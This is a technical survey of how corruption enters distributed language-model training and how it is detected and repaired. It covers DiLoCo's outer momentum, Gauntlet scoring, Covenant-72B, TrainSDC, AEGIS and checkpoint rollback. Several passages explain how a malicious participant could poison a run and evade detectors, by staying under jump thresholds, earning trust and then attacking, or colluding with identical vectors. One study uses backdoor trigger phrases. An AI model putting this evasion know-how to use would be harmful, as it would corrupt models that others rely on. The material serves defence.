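DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", is the best-known method for training full copies of a model with rare synchronisation. Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed it in *DiLoCo* (2023). One round goes as follows.

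1. Every worker starts from the shared weights $\theta_t$.
2. Each worker takes $H$ steps on its own data with its own optimiser, usually AdamW, and ends at weights $\theta_{t,i}$. In the main experiments $H$ was 500.
3. Each worker sends its pseudo-gradient, $\Delta_i=\theta_t-\theta_{t,i}$.
4. The system averages these into $P_t=\frac1N\sum_i\Delta_i$.
5. An outer optimiser uses $P_t$ to update the shared weights, and the next round begins.

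Subtracting the pseudo-gradient moves the shared weights towards the weights the workers ended up with. In the simplest version, federated averaging, the new shared weights are the average of the workers' weights.

One round is a natural length for a corrupted interval. The other workers receive only the final difference from a participant's $H$ local steps, not the losses or gradients along the way. A participant can therefore train on bad data for 500 steps or make up a vector without training, and either way the result enters the average once.

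Infrequent synchronisation offers some protection against accidental faults. A single corrupted gradient first passes through the worker's own clipping and optimiser. As calculated earlier, an isolated spike moves a weight by about 6 learning rates in total if $\beta_2$ is 0.95, while 30 ordinary steps in a constant direction move it by 30. Averaging then divides the error by the number of workers. The other copies also stay clean until the round ends, so the operator can discard a suspicious contribution. Douillard and colleagues found that training still works well when workers drop out, which suggests that discarding a contribution now and then would do little harm. None of this helps against a malicious worker, because it controls its own clipping and optimiser.

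### Outer momentum

In most versions of DiLoCo, the outer optimiser has a memory. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), a study of how the method behaves as models grow, describes the outer step as usually involving momentum. The common form is called Nesterov momentum. Sharma, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stability of Outer Nesterov Momentum on Stochastic Pseudo-Gradients*, set it out in two steps. The outer optimiser first adds the new average to a momentum buffer, which is a decaying sum of past averages:

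$$u_t=P_t+\beta u_{t-1}$$

It then moves the shared weights by a combination of the new average and the buffer, with $\alpha$ as the outer learning rate:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha P_t-\alpha\beta u_t$$ Douillard and colleagues used $\beta=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.7$.

Suppose one round's average contains an error $e$ and the following rounds are correct. In the bad round, the error moves the weights by $\alpha(1+\beta)e$. After $k$ more rounds the buffer still contains $\beta^k e$, which moves the weights by another $\alpha\beta^{k+1}e$. The total is

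$$\alpha e\,(1+\beta+\beta^2+\dots)=\frac{\alpha e}{1-\beta}$$

With $\beta=0.9$ this is $10\,\alpha e$, ten times the effect without momentum. Only $1.9\,\alpha e$ of it comes in the bad round itself. Ten rounds later the total has reached $7.2\,\alpha e$, and with 500 local steps per round those ten rounds contain 5,000 steps of honest training.

With DiLoCo's outer rate of 0.7, the total is $7e$. If one of eight workers caused the error, $e$ is an eighth of that worker's deviation, so the shared weights eventually move by seven eighths of that deviation, and the other seven workers hardly dilute it.

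Momentum also multiplies honest contributions by ten, so a bad round doesn't make up a larger share of the run's total movement. The calculation also assumes that later rounds don't react to the displacement, but honest workers would normally train some of it away. If local training recovers a tenth of any displacement per round, then with DiLoCo's settings the displacement peaks at about $2e$ three rounds after the bad one, returns to zero after about ten, and then overshoots by $0.7e$. The full factor of ten applies only where the loss is so flat that training doesn't correct the displacement.

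On a simple quadratic loss, a single error dies out as long as the outer steps are stable. If a round of local training recovers a share $\lambda$ of a displacement, Sharma and colleagues show that the average error shrinks only if

$$0<\alpha\lambda<\frac{2(1+\beta)}{1+2\beta}$$

The upper limit is 2 without momentum and 1.36 with $\beta=0.9$. DiLoCo's 0.7 is below both for any $\lambda$ up to 1. But the condition isn't sufficient, because noise from the workers' batches can make the typical size of the error grow even while its average shrinks. Sharma and colleagues prove that for a given outer rate, raising the momentum never increases how much noise training can tolerate.

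Outer momentum can turn repeated errors of ordinary size into divergence. *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay* (2026) tested a variant of DiLoCo in which contributions arrive late and are therefore computed from old weights. For models of 10 million and 1 billion weights, training diverged with the usual outer momentum of 0.9 but not without momentum. The workers were all honest, so the result doesn't show what a single poisoned round would do.

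### Which systems use it

Leaving out outer momentum makes the trained model worse. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, trained a model with 512 million weights to a loss of 2.76 with outer momentum and 2.87 without it. *SNOO* (2025), which applies the same outer step to a single worker, got its best results with a momentum of 0.9, but that setting was also the most sensitive to the number of local steps.

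Sarfi and colleagues replaced the shared momentum with a buffer on each worker. In their method, SparseLoCo, a worker sends only the largest few per cent of the values in its pseudo-gradient. It saves the rest in the buffer, whose values shrink by 5% per round, and adds them to its next pseudo-gradient. When workers sent about 3% of the values, the loss was 2.70, lower than with shared momentum.

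*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of 72 billion weights trained with this method and explains how some other large training runs over the internet worked.

| System | Who could take part | Where the memory of past rounds is kept |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 10 billion weights | approved participants | shared momentum, as in DiLoCo |
| Psyche Consilience, 40 billion weights | approved participants | on each worker |
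| The open run with 1.2 billion weights described earlier | anyone | on each worker |
| Covenant-72B | anyone | on each worker |

After the operator expels an attacker, a shared buffer still contains that worker's last contribution and keeps applying it. If each worker has its own buffer, the attacker's buffer leaves with it, and only the damage already done to the weights remains. The two large open runs in the table therefore avoid the tenfold effect, although their developers chose these methods mainly to reduce communication.

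### How Gauntlet scores contributions

The open run with 1.2 billion weights used a scoring system called Gauntlet. Participants, called peers, uploaded their pseudo-gradients every round. Validators, who had money at stake, scored the uploads, and the scores determined which peers were paid and whose pseudo-gradients were used to update the model.

The main test measures the loss on some random text before and after applying one peer's contribution:

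$$\text{score}_p=L(\theta_t)-L(\theta_t-b\,\Delta_p)$$

where $b$ is a small step size. A useful contribution has a positive score and a reversed one usually a negative score. The scores are too noisy to compare between rounds, so Lidin and colleagues rank the peers they test in each round and update a long-term rating, much as a chess federation would. They could test only five peers per round.

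A second test checks whether peers did their own work. Each peer must train on a particular piece of text, and its upload should lower the loss more on that text than on other text. An upload copied from another peer would not show this difference.

Cheaper checks run on many more peers. They catch late or missing uploads, wrong formats, and peers whose copy of the model is out of date. For the last of these, each peer sends two weights from every part of the model, and the validator computes

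$$\text{sync score}=\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\theta_i^{\text{validator}}-\theta_i^{\text{peer}}\right|$$

over the $n$ weights sent. The outer update in this run moves every weight up or down by exactly $\alpha$, so the result is roughly the number of updates by which the peer has strayed. A peer fails above 3. Each failed check cuts part of its overall score by a quarter, which leaves 24% after five failures. The sync score is effective against broken or neglected machines, but a malicious peer can keep a correct copy of the model, report the right weights and still upload a harmful contribution.

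The 15 peers with the highest overall scores enter the average with equal weight. In a simulation, the rating of a peer three rounds behind fell quickly, while the rating of a peer that processed twice the usual amount of text rose.

These tests are based on past contributions, so one oversized contribution could get through before its sender is downgraded. Lidin and colleagues say badly scaled contributions often get poor scores, but the validator keeps only the sign of each value before measuring the loss. Multiplying a whole contribution by a million would therefore not change its score.

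Normalisation is the main protection against oversized contributions. It scales every contribution to the same length before they are averaged. The system then keeps only the sign of each entry in the combined update, so no weight can move by more than $\alpha$ per round. Lidin and colleagues report that normalising greatly reduced the influence of bad peers, but give no figures.

An attacker can still concentrate its fixed length on a few values. Suppose 14 honest peers agree completely and each spread a length of 1 evenly over 10,000 values. Each value then gets $14\times0.01=0.14$ in total. An attacker who puts the same length into just 50 values gives each of them 0.141 and outvotes all 14 peers there. Real peers agree much less, so the attacker could control more than 50 values, but it could still move each one by only a small step per round.

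Payment also affects who attacks. Rewards grow with the square of the score, so a peer that splits its computers between two accounts, each with half the score, earns about half as much in total as it would with one account. This discourages people from registering repeatedly to make money, but it would not deter someone who wants to ruin the model and doesn't care about being paid.

### Covenant-72B

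Covenant-72B was a much larger test of the same approach. The model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and anyone could join without approval, although each peer was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Each round had 30 local steps, which took 20 minutes, followed by about 70 seconds of communication. A peer's contribution for a round came from training on roughly 12 million tokens.

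Gauntlet chose up to 20 contributors per round. The system scaled each contribution relative to the median length of that round's contributions, rather than to a fixed length. A single attacker can't move the median far, so it can't gain influence by sending a huge vector. On average, 24.4 peers submitted work each round, and the update included work from 16.9 of them. At least 70 peers contributed over the run.

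The gap of 7.5 peers per round is not a count of attacks, because the organisers deliberately kept spare peers active to replace any that left, and Gauntlet also rejected work that was poor but not malicious.

The finished model was about as good as comparable models trained in data centres. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, but was weaker on some other tests. These results would have revealed a collapse or a severe failure to converge, but they might not reveal a small loss of quality, because the models differed in data and training methods.

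Late in training, the loss stopped falling. The team lowered the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65, which helped. There is no evidence that poisoning contributed to the plateau. The improvement is slight evidence against it, since a lower learning rate reduces the effect of random noise but not the error caused by a constant bias.

The completed run shows that open participation can work when most peers want to be paid for useful training, but not that it can resist a determined attacker. The experiment included no planned attack, and it is unclear from the results whether anyone seriously tried one. An attacker could contribute honestly for weeks, earn a high rating and then send harmful updates of normal length. This would be expensive, since a good rating requires real work on powerful hardware, but the rewards would cover part of the cost.

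The only failure documented in these open-run reports was a design problem. In an early version of Gauntlet, Lidin and colleagues let the peers' models differ slightly from the validator's. A bad score could then result from either a bad contribution or just the difference between models, so they went back to keeping all copies the same.

Dolatabadi and colleagues planted attackers in a realistic internet-style run, with 128 workers on machines rented from Amazon. In most stages, three of the eight workers were malicious, and 15% of the attackers were active at once. Training broke down without the SENTINEL detector but continued with it. However, those attackers chose at random from the researchers' own list of attacks. A real opponent could study the detector and look for an attack that isn't on the list.

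## Which signals show that a run is being corrupted?

The training loss, which every team watches, misses most corruption. When Zheng and colleagues injected faults into training runs at ByteDance, the loss revealed only 16% of them, on average 127 steps after they occurred. Signals measured closer to the calculation catch more faults, and sooner, but usually add more overhead or cover only part of the model.

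| Signal | What it measures | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | how wrong the predictions are | large errors, often late | small or slow damage | none |
| Infinite and NaN values | whether the loss and gradients are finite | overflow and undefined results | every finite error, however large | almost none |
| Gradient norm before clipping | length of the gradient | large errors in the backward pass | most forward-pass errors, and wrong gradients of normal length | almost none, since clipping needs it anyway |
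| Size of the optimiser's update | how far a step moves the weights | errors that suddenly change the step | small or gradual errors | 1% of training time in one test, 12% in another |
| Attention logits | largest attention score between two tokens | extreme errors in the scores | errors elsewhere in the model | low, if the attention code can report the scores |
| One worker against its peers | how unusual one worker's values are | a single worker that is far off | colluders, and errors within normal variation | low, but needs separate values from each worker |
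| Checksums across replicas | whether all copies of the weights match | errors made after the averaging | every error that entered the average | low |
| Repeated computation | whether the same work gives the same result twice | errors that don't recur in the repeat | bad data, and parts that nobody repeats | under 1% for samples, about double the work for everything |

### Loss, gradient norm and attention logits

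Zheng and colleagues compared five methods on the injected faults.

| Method | Faults caught | Average delay, in steps | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 16% | 127 | 0% |
| Gradient norm | 17% | 109 | 0% |
| Limits on the optimiser's running averages | 33% | 25 | 1% |
| Replaying the work and comparing fingerprints | 91% | 3 | 3.9% |
| Storing and comparing every value | 100% | 0 | over 1,000% |

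SDCHunter, their own replay system, starts only after something else looks suspicious, so it can confirm corruption but doesn't give the first warning.

Loss is a poor signal of corruption partly because training absorbs many errors. When researchers changed 10% of the values in the calculation by 1% or 10%, the loss at first stayed within 5% of the clean run's. An engineer watching a real run has no clean run to compare it with. Even on healthy hardware, a different network layout changed the loss slightly because the machines added up the gradients in a different order.

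The gradient norm gives a clearer signal, but only for some faults. In Altenbernd and colleagues' experiments, only faults in the backward pass made it spike. Large norms also occur in healthy training, so a jump alone doesn't prove anything is wrong.

An oversized gradient from one worker is easier to detect if the software measures each worker's norm before averaging, rather than only the norm of the average. Suppose 1,000 workers normally send similar gradients of length 1, and one sends a gradient of length 100. The average becomes at most about 10% longer, which could pass for ordinary variation, but the faulty worker's own norm rises a hundredfold, which a check on each worker would easily catch.

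Attention logits, the scores that the model turns into attention weights, can reveal some forward-pass faults that the gradient norm misses. Normally the largest logit changes smoothly from step to step. Faults in one matrix multiplication, apparently the one that computes the logits, pushed it to between 3,000 and $3\times10^{20}$. Altenbernd and colleagues argue that even an unusually large weight update couldn't cause such a jump, so it is strong evidence of corruption. But faults in the other 14 matrix multiplications they tested produced no such outliers.

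They also suggest combining these signals with hardware temperature and power consumption, but the production data gives little support for this. Zheng and colleagues found no unusual temperatures or clock frequencies on defective GPUs, and the number of memory errors the hardware reported was unrelated to the silent ones.

### A detector based on the size of the update

Altenbernd and colleagues built their detector around the change that the optimiser is about to make to the weights. They divide the weights into groups $P$ and write $U_{t,p}$ for the change to weight $p$ at step $t$, leaving out weight decay. The size of the update is the root mean square change in the group where it is largest:

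$$R_t=\max_P\sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}U_{t,p}^2}$$

After an injected fault, $R_t$ jumped immediately, while the loss rose gradually over the following steps. The detector therefore looks for jumps in $R_t$, and gives them more weight if the gradient norm $G_t$ before clipping has also risen:

$$\Delta R_t=|R_t-R_{t-1}|,\qquad \Delta G_t=\max(0,\;G_t-G_{t-1})$$

It raises an alarm if

$$\Delta R_t>\frac{\mu}{\alpha\sqrt{\Delta G_t}}$$

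where $\mu$ is the average $\Delta R_t$ during warm-up and $\alpha$ sets the sensitivity. It also raises an alarm whenever the gradient norm is infinite or NaN.

With their setting of $\alpha=0.05$, the threshold is $20\mu/\sqrt{\Delta G_t}$. If the gradient norm rises by 1, the update size has to change by more than 20 times the usual amount to trigger an alarm. If the norm rises by 100, it has to change by more than twice the usual amount. If the norm stays the same or falls, the threshold is infinite and this test can't raise an alarm.

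After an alarm, the software recomputes the step from the same weights and data. A healthy machine should give the same $\Delta R_t$ both times, so a different value points to a fault.

The team tested this by repeating the 10,000-step runs described earlier with the detector switched on.

| Final loss | 60 million weights | 350 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 3.50 | 3.25 | 3.26 |
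| With faults | 3.61 | 3.37 | 3.34 |
| With faults, detection and recomputation | 3.50 | 3.25 | 3.26 |

Detection and recomputation brought the loss back to that of the clean run, and the detector slowed training by about 1% or less. However, the researchers had chosen faults with a large effect, which probably also made them easier to detect. They also switched the faults off during recomputation, so the second attempt was always correct.

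Repeating a computation on the same GPU and comparing the results can miss an error, because a defective chip might make the same mistake twice. Altenbernd and colleagues expect the results to differ in most cases, since the GPU doesn't schedule its work identically each time. But some of the defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues examined gave a wrong result in every replay. Repeating the work on a different GPU would avoid this problem.

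### Why identical copies can all be wrong

All workers should hold the same weights after each step, and comparing a checksum (a short fingerprint) of each worker's copy takes little compute. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that this check doesn't detect errors from the forward or backward pass that spread through the averaging.

In the opening example with four workers, one bad gradient moved the weight to 0.78 on all four machines, so their fingerprints match. If the average had been correct but one worker's optimiser had stored 0.88 instead of 0.98, that worker's fingerprint would have differed from the other three.

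Comparing the workers' gradients before averaging them would be early enough to stop a poisoned update, but honest gradients also differ because each worker processes different text. The operator can either judge whether one worker's gradient is unusually far from the others or have someone repeat that worker's calculation on the same text.

### TrainSDC combines both methods

Xia and colleagues use both methods in TrainSDC, along with a third protection that prevents damage without detecting anything.

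**Comparing workers.** In a transformer, each attention or MLP block adds its output to the vector that represents a token. TrainSDC measures how much the addition enlarges the vectors:

$$g=\log R(x_{\text{out}})-\log R(x_{\text{in}})$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the values. Since all workers hold the same weights, $g$ should be similar on all of them even though they read different text. Suppose five workers have values between 0.02 and 0.03 and the sixth has 0.9, which means its vectors have grown about two and a half times. TrainSDC subtracts the median of the other workers from each worker's value and raises an alarm if the difference is far outside its recent range.

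Errors in queries and keys hardly change the size of later values, so the comparison between workers tends to miss them, even though they can do lasting damage. TrainSDC therefore computes all queries and keys twice and compares 128-bit fingerprints. In the tests, this caught every error injected directly into the queries and keys.

**Scaling the gradients**, the method described earlier, makes the most dangerous bit flips shrink a gradient instead of enlarging it. These tests used a scaling factor of $2^{15}$, or 32,768.

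The researchers compared TrainSDC with other protections on Llama 3.2-1B, a model with about a billion weights. The last two columns show how much higher the final loss was than in a clean run, with 10 and 100,000 corrupted values per fault.

| Protection | Slowdown | 10 values | 100,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.017 | diverged |
| Loss-spike check | about 0% | 0.017 | 0.115 |
| Check for infinite and NaN values | about 0% | 0.017 | 0.118 |
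| Checksums in attention only | 7.7% | 0.018 | 0.107 |
| Learned detector reading training statistics | 13.5% | 0.017 | 0.094 |
| Update-size detector of Altenbernd and colleagues | 12.1% | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| TrainSDC | 1.7% | below 0.0001 | 0.0006 |

With 10 corrupted values, the checks on the loss and on infinite values made no difference to the final loss. The update-size detector removed about a third of the damage, and TrainSDC removed almost all of it. With 100,000 corrupted values, the loss and infinite-value checks left much more damage than the update-size detector, which works better on large errors.

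The comparison favours TrainSDC in several ways. Xia and colleagues chose the fault model, designed their protections around what they learned from it, and ran the tests themselves. They assumed that a fault does not recur when the software repeats a calculation, and they switched faults off during every replay. A permanent defect could corrupt both copies of a query in the same way, so their fingerprints would match. The faults were also far more frequent than real ones, occurring at almost every step.

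The results are weaker evidence about detection than the table suggests. With 10 corrupted values, TrainSDC's two checks caught only 43% of the forward-pass faults on this model, yet gradient scaling alone reduced the final deviation from 0.017 to 0.0003. Most of the benefit with few corrupted values therefore came from making errors harmless rather than detecting them. With 100,000 corrupted values, scaling alone ended in infinite values, and the run needed the other two protections as well.

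Altenbernd and colleagues found that the update-size detector slowed training by about 1%, while Xia and colleagues measured 12%. Shorter steps could account for the difference. The detector's work per step depends mainly on the number of weights, but the duration of a step also depends on how much text each GPU processes. In the original test with 1.3 billion weights, detection added 0.07 seconds to an 11.6-second step. The same 0.07 seconds would be 12% of a 0.6-second step.

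### AEGIS checks the arithmetic during training

AEGIS, the detector that Lei and colleagues used at ByteDance, checks individual calculations instead of waiting for their effects on training. Its main check uses the fact that a matrix product has to satisfy

$$(AB)\mathbf 1=A(B\mathbf 1)$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, so that multiplying by it adds up each row. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

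The rows of the result add up to 41 and 93. The rows of the second matrix add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying the first matrix by these sums also gives 41 and 93. If a faulty chip returned 54 instead of 50, the second row would add up to 97 instead of 93, and the check would fail. For large matrices, the check takes far less computation than repeating the multiplication.

Rounding makes this harder because the two sums differ slightly even on a healthy chip. The check needs a threshold to allow for that difference, so it can miss small errors. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) avoids the threshold by working with integers, which computers can add and multiply exactly. Its method can still raise a false alarm if the checking calculation itself goes wrong. Language-model training mostly uses floating-point numbers, so AEGIS reduces the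 rounding error instead. GPUs usually add up products in a 32-bit format before rounding the result to 16 bits, and AEGIS takes its sums before that rounding.

In injection tests, the 32-bit sums caught 98% of errors that were only as large as the typical rounding difference between those sums. Sums of the rounded 16-bit results caught a similar share only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger.

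Attention has a cheap check of its own. Because the attention weights for each token add up to 1, the gradients for the values, $dV$, must have the same column sums as the gradients for the output, $dO$:

$$\mathbf 1^{\!\top} dV=\mathbf 1^{\!\top} dO$$

An error in an earlier attention calculation also breaks this equality if it stops the weights from adding up to 1.

To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results after the forward pass and computes them again for the backward pass. AEGIS also takes a fingerprint of the results each time and compares the two. This covers normalisation and other operations that the matrix check can't handle.

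When a matrix sum looks suspicious, AEGIS saves the row with the largest discrepancy, repeats that part of the calculation while the GPU would otherwise be waiting for data, and compares the results bit by bit. It reports a fault only if the results differ.

AEGIS found 12 of the 18 incidents mentioned earlier by comparing repeated work, and the other six through the algebraic checks and related warnings. Most of the 18 caused no visible failure. The algebraic checks might have found more if the team had run them on every calculation instead of a sample. AEGIS slowed training by 0.86% in production, and by about 2.4% on average in separate tests with every check switched on.

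Thirteen of the incidents occurred in the first half of the deployment and five in the second. Lei and colleagues attribute the drop to removing faulty GPUs. AEGIS also caught a software bug that had looked like a hardware fault. The bug wrote data to the wrong place in memory.

The team then ran a training task ten times on each of eight machines with known faults. AEGIS detected all eight, though no single check in it caught them all, while the manufacturer's diagnostic tests found two. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the diagnostic tests, because these machines had passed stress tests before entering service, but it shows that a machine can pass such tests and still corrupt training.

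Checking everything would slow training far more. When Zheng and colleagues took fingerprints after every calculation, training slowed by 684%, and coverage was still only 74%. Taking them only where GPUs exchange data slowed training by 4.3%, but coverage was 6%. Detailed monitoring can also hide a fault by changing the timing of the work, and on two defective GPUs it made the errors less frequent.

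### Why most alarms can be false

A more sensitive threshold catches more faults but raises more false alarms. Xia and colleagues measured this for the comparison between workers, using 200 clean steps and 48 faults of 10 values each on Llama 3.2-1B. At the most sensitive setting, the check caught all 48 faults but raised an alarm on 33 of the clean steps. At the setting they chose, it raised no false alarms but caught only 17 of the faults.

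In a longer test on two models, the chosen setting gave one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. This sounds rare, but over 100,000 steps it comes to

$$\frac{100{,}000}{1{,}628}\approx 61$$

false alarms. If a step takes ten seconds, 100,000 steps take nearly 12 days. At the rate AEGIS found, a run on 10,000 GPUs would have one or two real incidents in that time. Even if the detector caught both, and each raised one alarm, only about 3% of its alarms would be real.

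This estimate is based on a single false alarm, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 340 per 100,000 steps. A real incident can also corrupt many steps and raise several alarms, which would improve the ratio of true to false alarms. Xia and colleagues used only six workers, so it is unclear how the false-alarm rate would change with thousands.

The time lost to 61 false alarms depends on how engineers respond. Repeating 61 steps takes about ten minutes. If engineers stopped the run for an hour after each alarm, they would lose 61 hours out of 278, or 22% of the time. An alarm from the low-compute test should therefore trigger a second, more reliable test before anyone stops the run or removes a machine.

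This is why AEGIS confirms suspicious results by comparing them bit for bit. This works only if healthy hardware always gives exactly the same result for the same work, so the software must fix the order of additions and other details that normally vary. Zheng and colleagues found that fixing these details changed the time per step by less than 0.01% at ByteDance.

AEGIS also issues a warning, which it can't confirm, when one worker's discrepancy is far larger than those of its peers. It issued 21 of these warnings during the deployment. Eleven came from GPUs with faults that engineers could reproduce, and six came from one GPU that looked suspicious for a month but passed every offline test. Three of the other four occurred during warm-up, when unusual values are common.

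Altenbernd and colleagues saw no false alarms from their update-size detector during clean training. If this result covers all 21 of their clean runs of 10,000 steps, the true false-alarm rate is probably below 1.5 per 100,000 steps. But they tested the detector on a single GPU. If 1,000 workers each ran it and each had one false alarm per 100,000 steps, about 1% of all steps would have an alarm somewhere. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that a single test after the averaging would avoid this, because all workers would reach the same decision. However, that test would be less sensitive, since averaging dilutes a single worker's error.

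### When an attacker stays below the thresholds

Unlike a random fault, a malicious worker can adapt to the detector's thresholds. It can calculate the same statistics as the detector and weaken its contribution until it passes. Infinite values, extreme gradient norms and sudden jumps in the update therefore reveal only attackers who don't take this precaution.

Detectors that look for jumps are especially easy to avoid. The update-size detector compares each step with the previous one. Suppose an attacker makes the update larger by $\mu$ at each step while the gradient norm barely rises. After 100 steps the update is $100\mu$ larger, but no single change has come near the detector's threshold, which is at least $20\mu$.

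Checks that run on the worker's own machine offer even less protection. A malicious participant can switch off AEGIS or report false checksums. It can also do all the arithmetic correctly on harmful data, which passes the checks without any tampering.

Comparing workers still helps catch an attacker whose updates are far from the others', but not one whose updates stay within the workers' normal variation, as the twelve colluders' did in the earlier example with fifty workers. SENTINEL, the detector for models split into stages, also missed gradients with reversed signs.

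A longer record of each worker can reveal a small bias that a single step can't. Behfar and Mortier (2026), in *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training*, calculate how many observations this takes. For a bias $b$ hidden in noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection needs

$$K\ge\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{b^2}$$

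observations of the same worker. If the bias is a tenth of the noise, $K$ is about 785. In a data centre where every worker contributes at every step, that takes 785 steps. A phone that takes part in 5% of the rounds would need about 15,700 rounds. The test would also accuse one honest worker in 20. Lowering that to one in 100,000 raises $K$ to about 2,800. An attacker who can return under a new name could avoid the test altogether.

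Behfar and Mortier propose training several models at once, each with a different random selection of participants, and watching for models that drift apart. They prove that after one round the expected squared distance between two models is

$$\frac{2\eta^2}{n}\Big(p(1-p)\lVert b\rVert^2+p\,\sigma_m^2+(1-p)\,\sigma_h^2\Big)$$

where $n$ participants train each model, $p$ is the share of attackers, $b$ is their bias, and $\sigma_m^2$ and $\sigma_h^2$ are the total variances of the malicious and honest updates. They conclude that poisoning makes the models diverge.

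That conclusion doesn't hold for every attack. If colluders all send the same vector, $\sigma_m^2$ is zero. With 24% colluders, each one standard deviation away from the honest mean in every weight, the expression in brackets is

$$0.24\times0.76\,\sigma_h^2+0.76\,\sigma_h^2\approx0.94\,\sigma_h^2$$

which is less than the $\sigma_h^2$ of a clean run. The attack would make the models slightly more alike. Behfar and Mortier also compare the models' losses on a fixed set of text, which could still reveal damage if some models suffer more than others.

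They report that their method detects poisoning earlier than a method based on each participant's history. They simulated up to 100 devices with a small pool of sentence openings, and the attackers added trigger phrases to their text. The experiment therefore tested whether the method detects backdoors, and provides little evidence about attacks meant to stop a model from converging.

Repeating the work remains effective against a subtle attacker if someone else does it. Suppose a trusted machine recomputes a random share $q$ of all contributions, and the attackers send $m$ poisoned ones. The chance of checking at least one of these is

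$$1-(1-q)^m$$

With $q=1\%$, the chance of checking at least one poisoned contribution is 1% if there is only one, but 95% if there are 300. Random checks therefore complement limits on the size of each contribution. An attacker usually has to send a large contribution to do damage in one step, and a limit can catch that. An attacker who sends small contributions has to continue for many steps, which gives random checks more chances to find one. In the earlier attack on a single weight, 27 attackers poisoned 50 updates. With 1% of contributions checked, the operator could expect to find a poisoned one by about the fourth update.

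To check a worker's gradient, a trusted machine must recompute it from the data the worker should have used and compare the results. If participants choose their own data, a gradient computed correctly from bad text will pass this check. The two results can match exactly in a data centre with identical GPUs, but in a run over the internet, different chips may round differently, so the operator would have to allow small differences.

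Loss on clean text chosen by the operator also remains useful, because it measures the harm directly. An attacker can make its contribution look normal, but if the contribution damages the model's predictions, this loss will be higher than it would have been with clean training. The open runs described earlier apply the same idea to individual participants by testing whether each contribution lowers the loss. Because the loss is noisy, a contribution that does very little harm at each step can look the same as an honest one that happened to be unhelpful. Without a clean run for comparison, the operator may notice only that training is slower than expected.

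## Can a run be repaired after an alarm?

The operator can usually repair a run if they still have a checkpoint from before the corruption and can stop the cause from recurring. Other responses take less compute, but each restores only part of what a poisoned update damages, and some work only before the workers apply the update.

| Response | What it restores | What it leaves as it was | Main cost |
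|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the step | the correct update | a defective chip, which can fail again | one step |
| Drop one worker's contribution | an average of the other workers | updates already applied | that worker's share of the batch |
| Skip batches | nothing by itself | weights and optimiser state | unused data |
| Reset momentum | the optimiser's running averages | displaced weights | a few erratic steps |
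| Return to a checkpoint | weights and optimiser state | the cause | all steps since the checkpoint |
| Remove the machine or participant | nothing by itself | damage already done | finding the culprit, then a restart |

### Why the delay before the alarm matters

Suppose a run saves a checkpoint every 500 steps. A poisoned update enters at step 10,200, and the alarm comes at step 11,400. The checkpoints from steps 10,500 and 11,000 contain the damage, so the last clean one is from step 10,000. Restarting from it discards 1,400 steps of training. If the software keeps only the latest two checkpoints, it will have deleted every clean one by the time of the alarm.

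The run loses 1,400 steps, 200 between the last clean checkpoint and the corruption and 1,200 between the corruption and the alarm. Saving every 100 steps would reduce the loss only to 1,300 steps. An alarm 1,000 steps sooner would reduce it to 400, and the last clean checkpoint would still be the most recent one saved.

When the detection delay is short, the checkpoint interval matters more than the delay. Suppose one detector raises the alarm 125 steps after a fault and another after 25. With a checkpoint every 500 steps, the last checkpoint before the fault is on average 250 steps earlier, so rolling back to it loses an average of 375 steps with the first detector and 275 with the second.

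Operators delete old checkpoints mainly to save storage. If each weight and its two Adam averages take 4 bytes apiece, one checkpoint of a model with 70 billion weights takes 840 gigabytes. An operator can instead keep the latest few checkpoints and only every tenth older one. In the example this would preserve step 10,000, but in a less lucky case the run would have to go back several thousand steps further.

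Rolling back can also set training back further than the fault did. Altenbernd and colleagues found that each fault they injected set training back by 30 to 40 steps on average. Discarding 1,400 steps to undo one such fault would set training back about forty times as far as leaving it alone. Before deciding, the operator can replay a few hundred steps from the clean checkpoint and compare the loss with the original run's loss at the same steps.

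### What a checkpoint has to contain

The operator has to restore the optimiser state as well as the weights, so a useful checkpoint holds both. If the operator combines clean weights from step 10,000 with Adam's averages from step 11,400, any spike stored in those averages still affects the run. An infinite second average would freeze the restored weights just as it froze the damaged ones. In runs that synchronise rarely, the operator must also restore the outer momentum or the buffers on each worker.

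Very frequent checkpoints help a training job recover from failures, which is a different problem from repairing a poisoned run. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes ByteRobust, a system that detects failures in large training jobs and restarts them. It can save a checkpoint at every step, copying it to another machine's memory while training continues. In tests with up to 16,384 GPUs, this slowed training by less than 0.9%. Each save interrupted training for at most 0.04 seconds, compared with 7 to 13 seconds for an ordinary save.

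ByteRobust recovers from a crash by loading the latest available checkpoint, so the job loses very little work. After silent corruption, however, that checkpoint is the one most likely to be contaminated. If a system saved every step but kept only the last two checkpoints, both would be contaminated by the time an alarm came one step late. A system that saves frequently therefore also needs to keep some older checkpoints.

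### Repairs before the update is applied

Repeating a flagged step restored the clean loss in the experiments described earlier, but the researchers had switched the fault off for the repeat. On real hardware, whether a repeat works depends on the defect. Lei and colleagues trained a small language model 50 times on a GPU with a known fault, and the loss diverged from the correct values in only one run, so a repeat on that GPU would nearly always succeed. Other defective GPUs gave a wrong result in every replay, so a repeat on the same GPU would reproduce the error.

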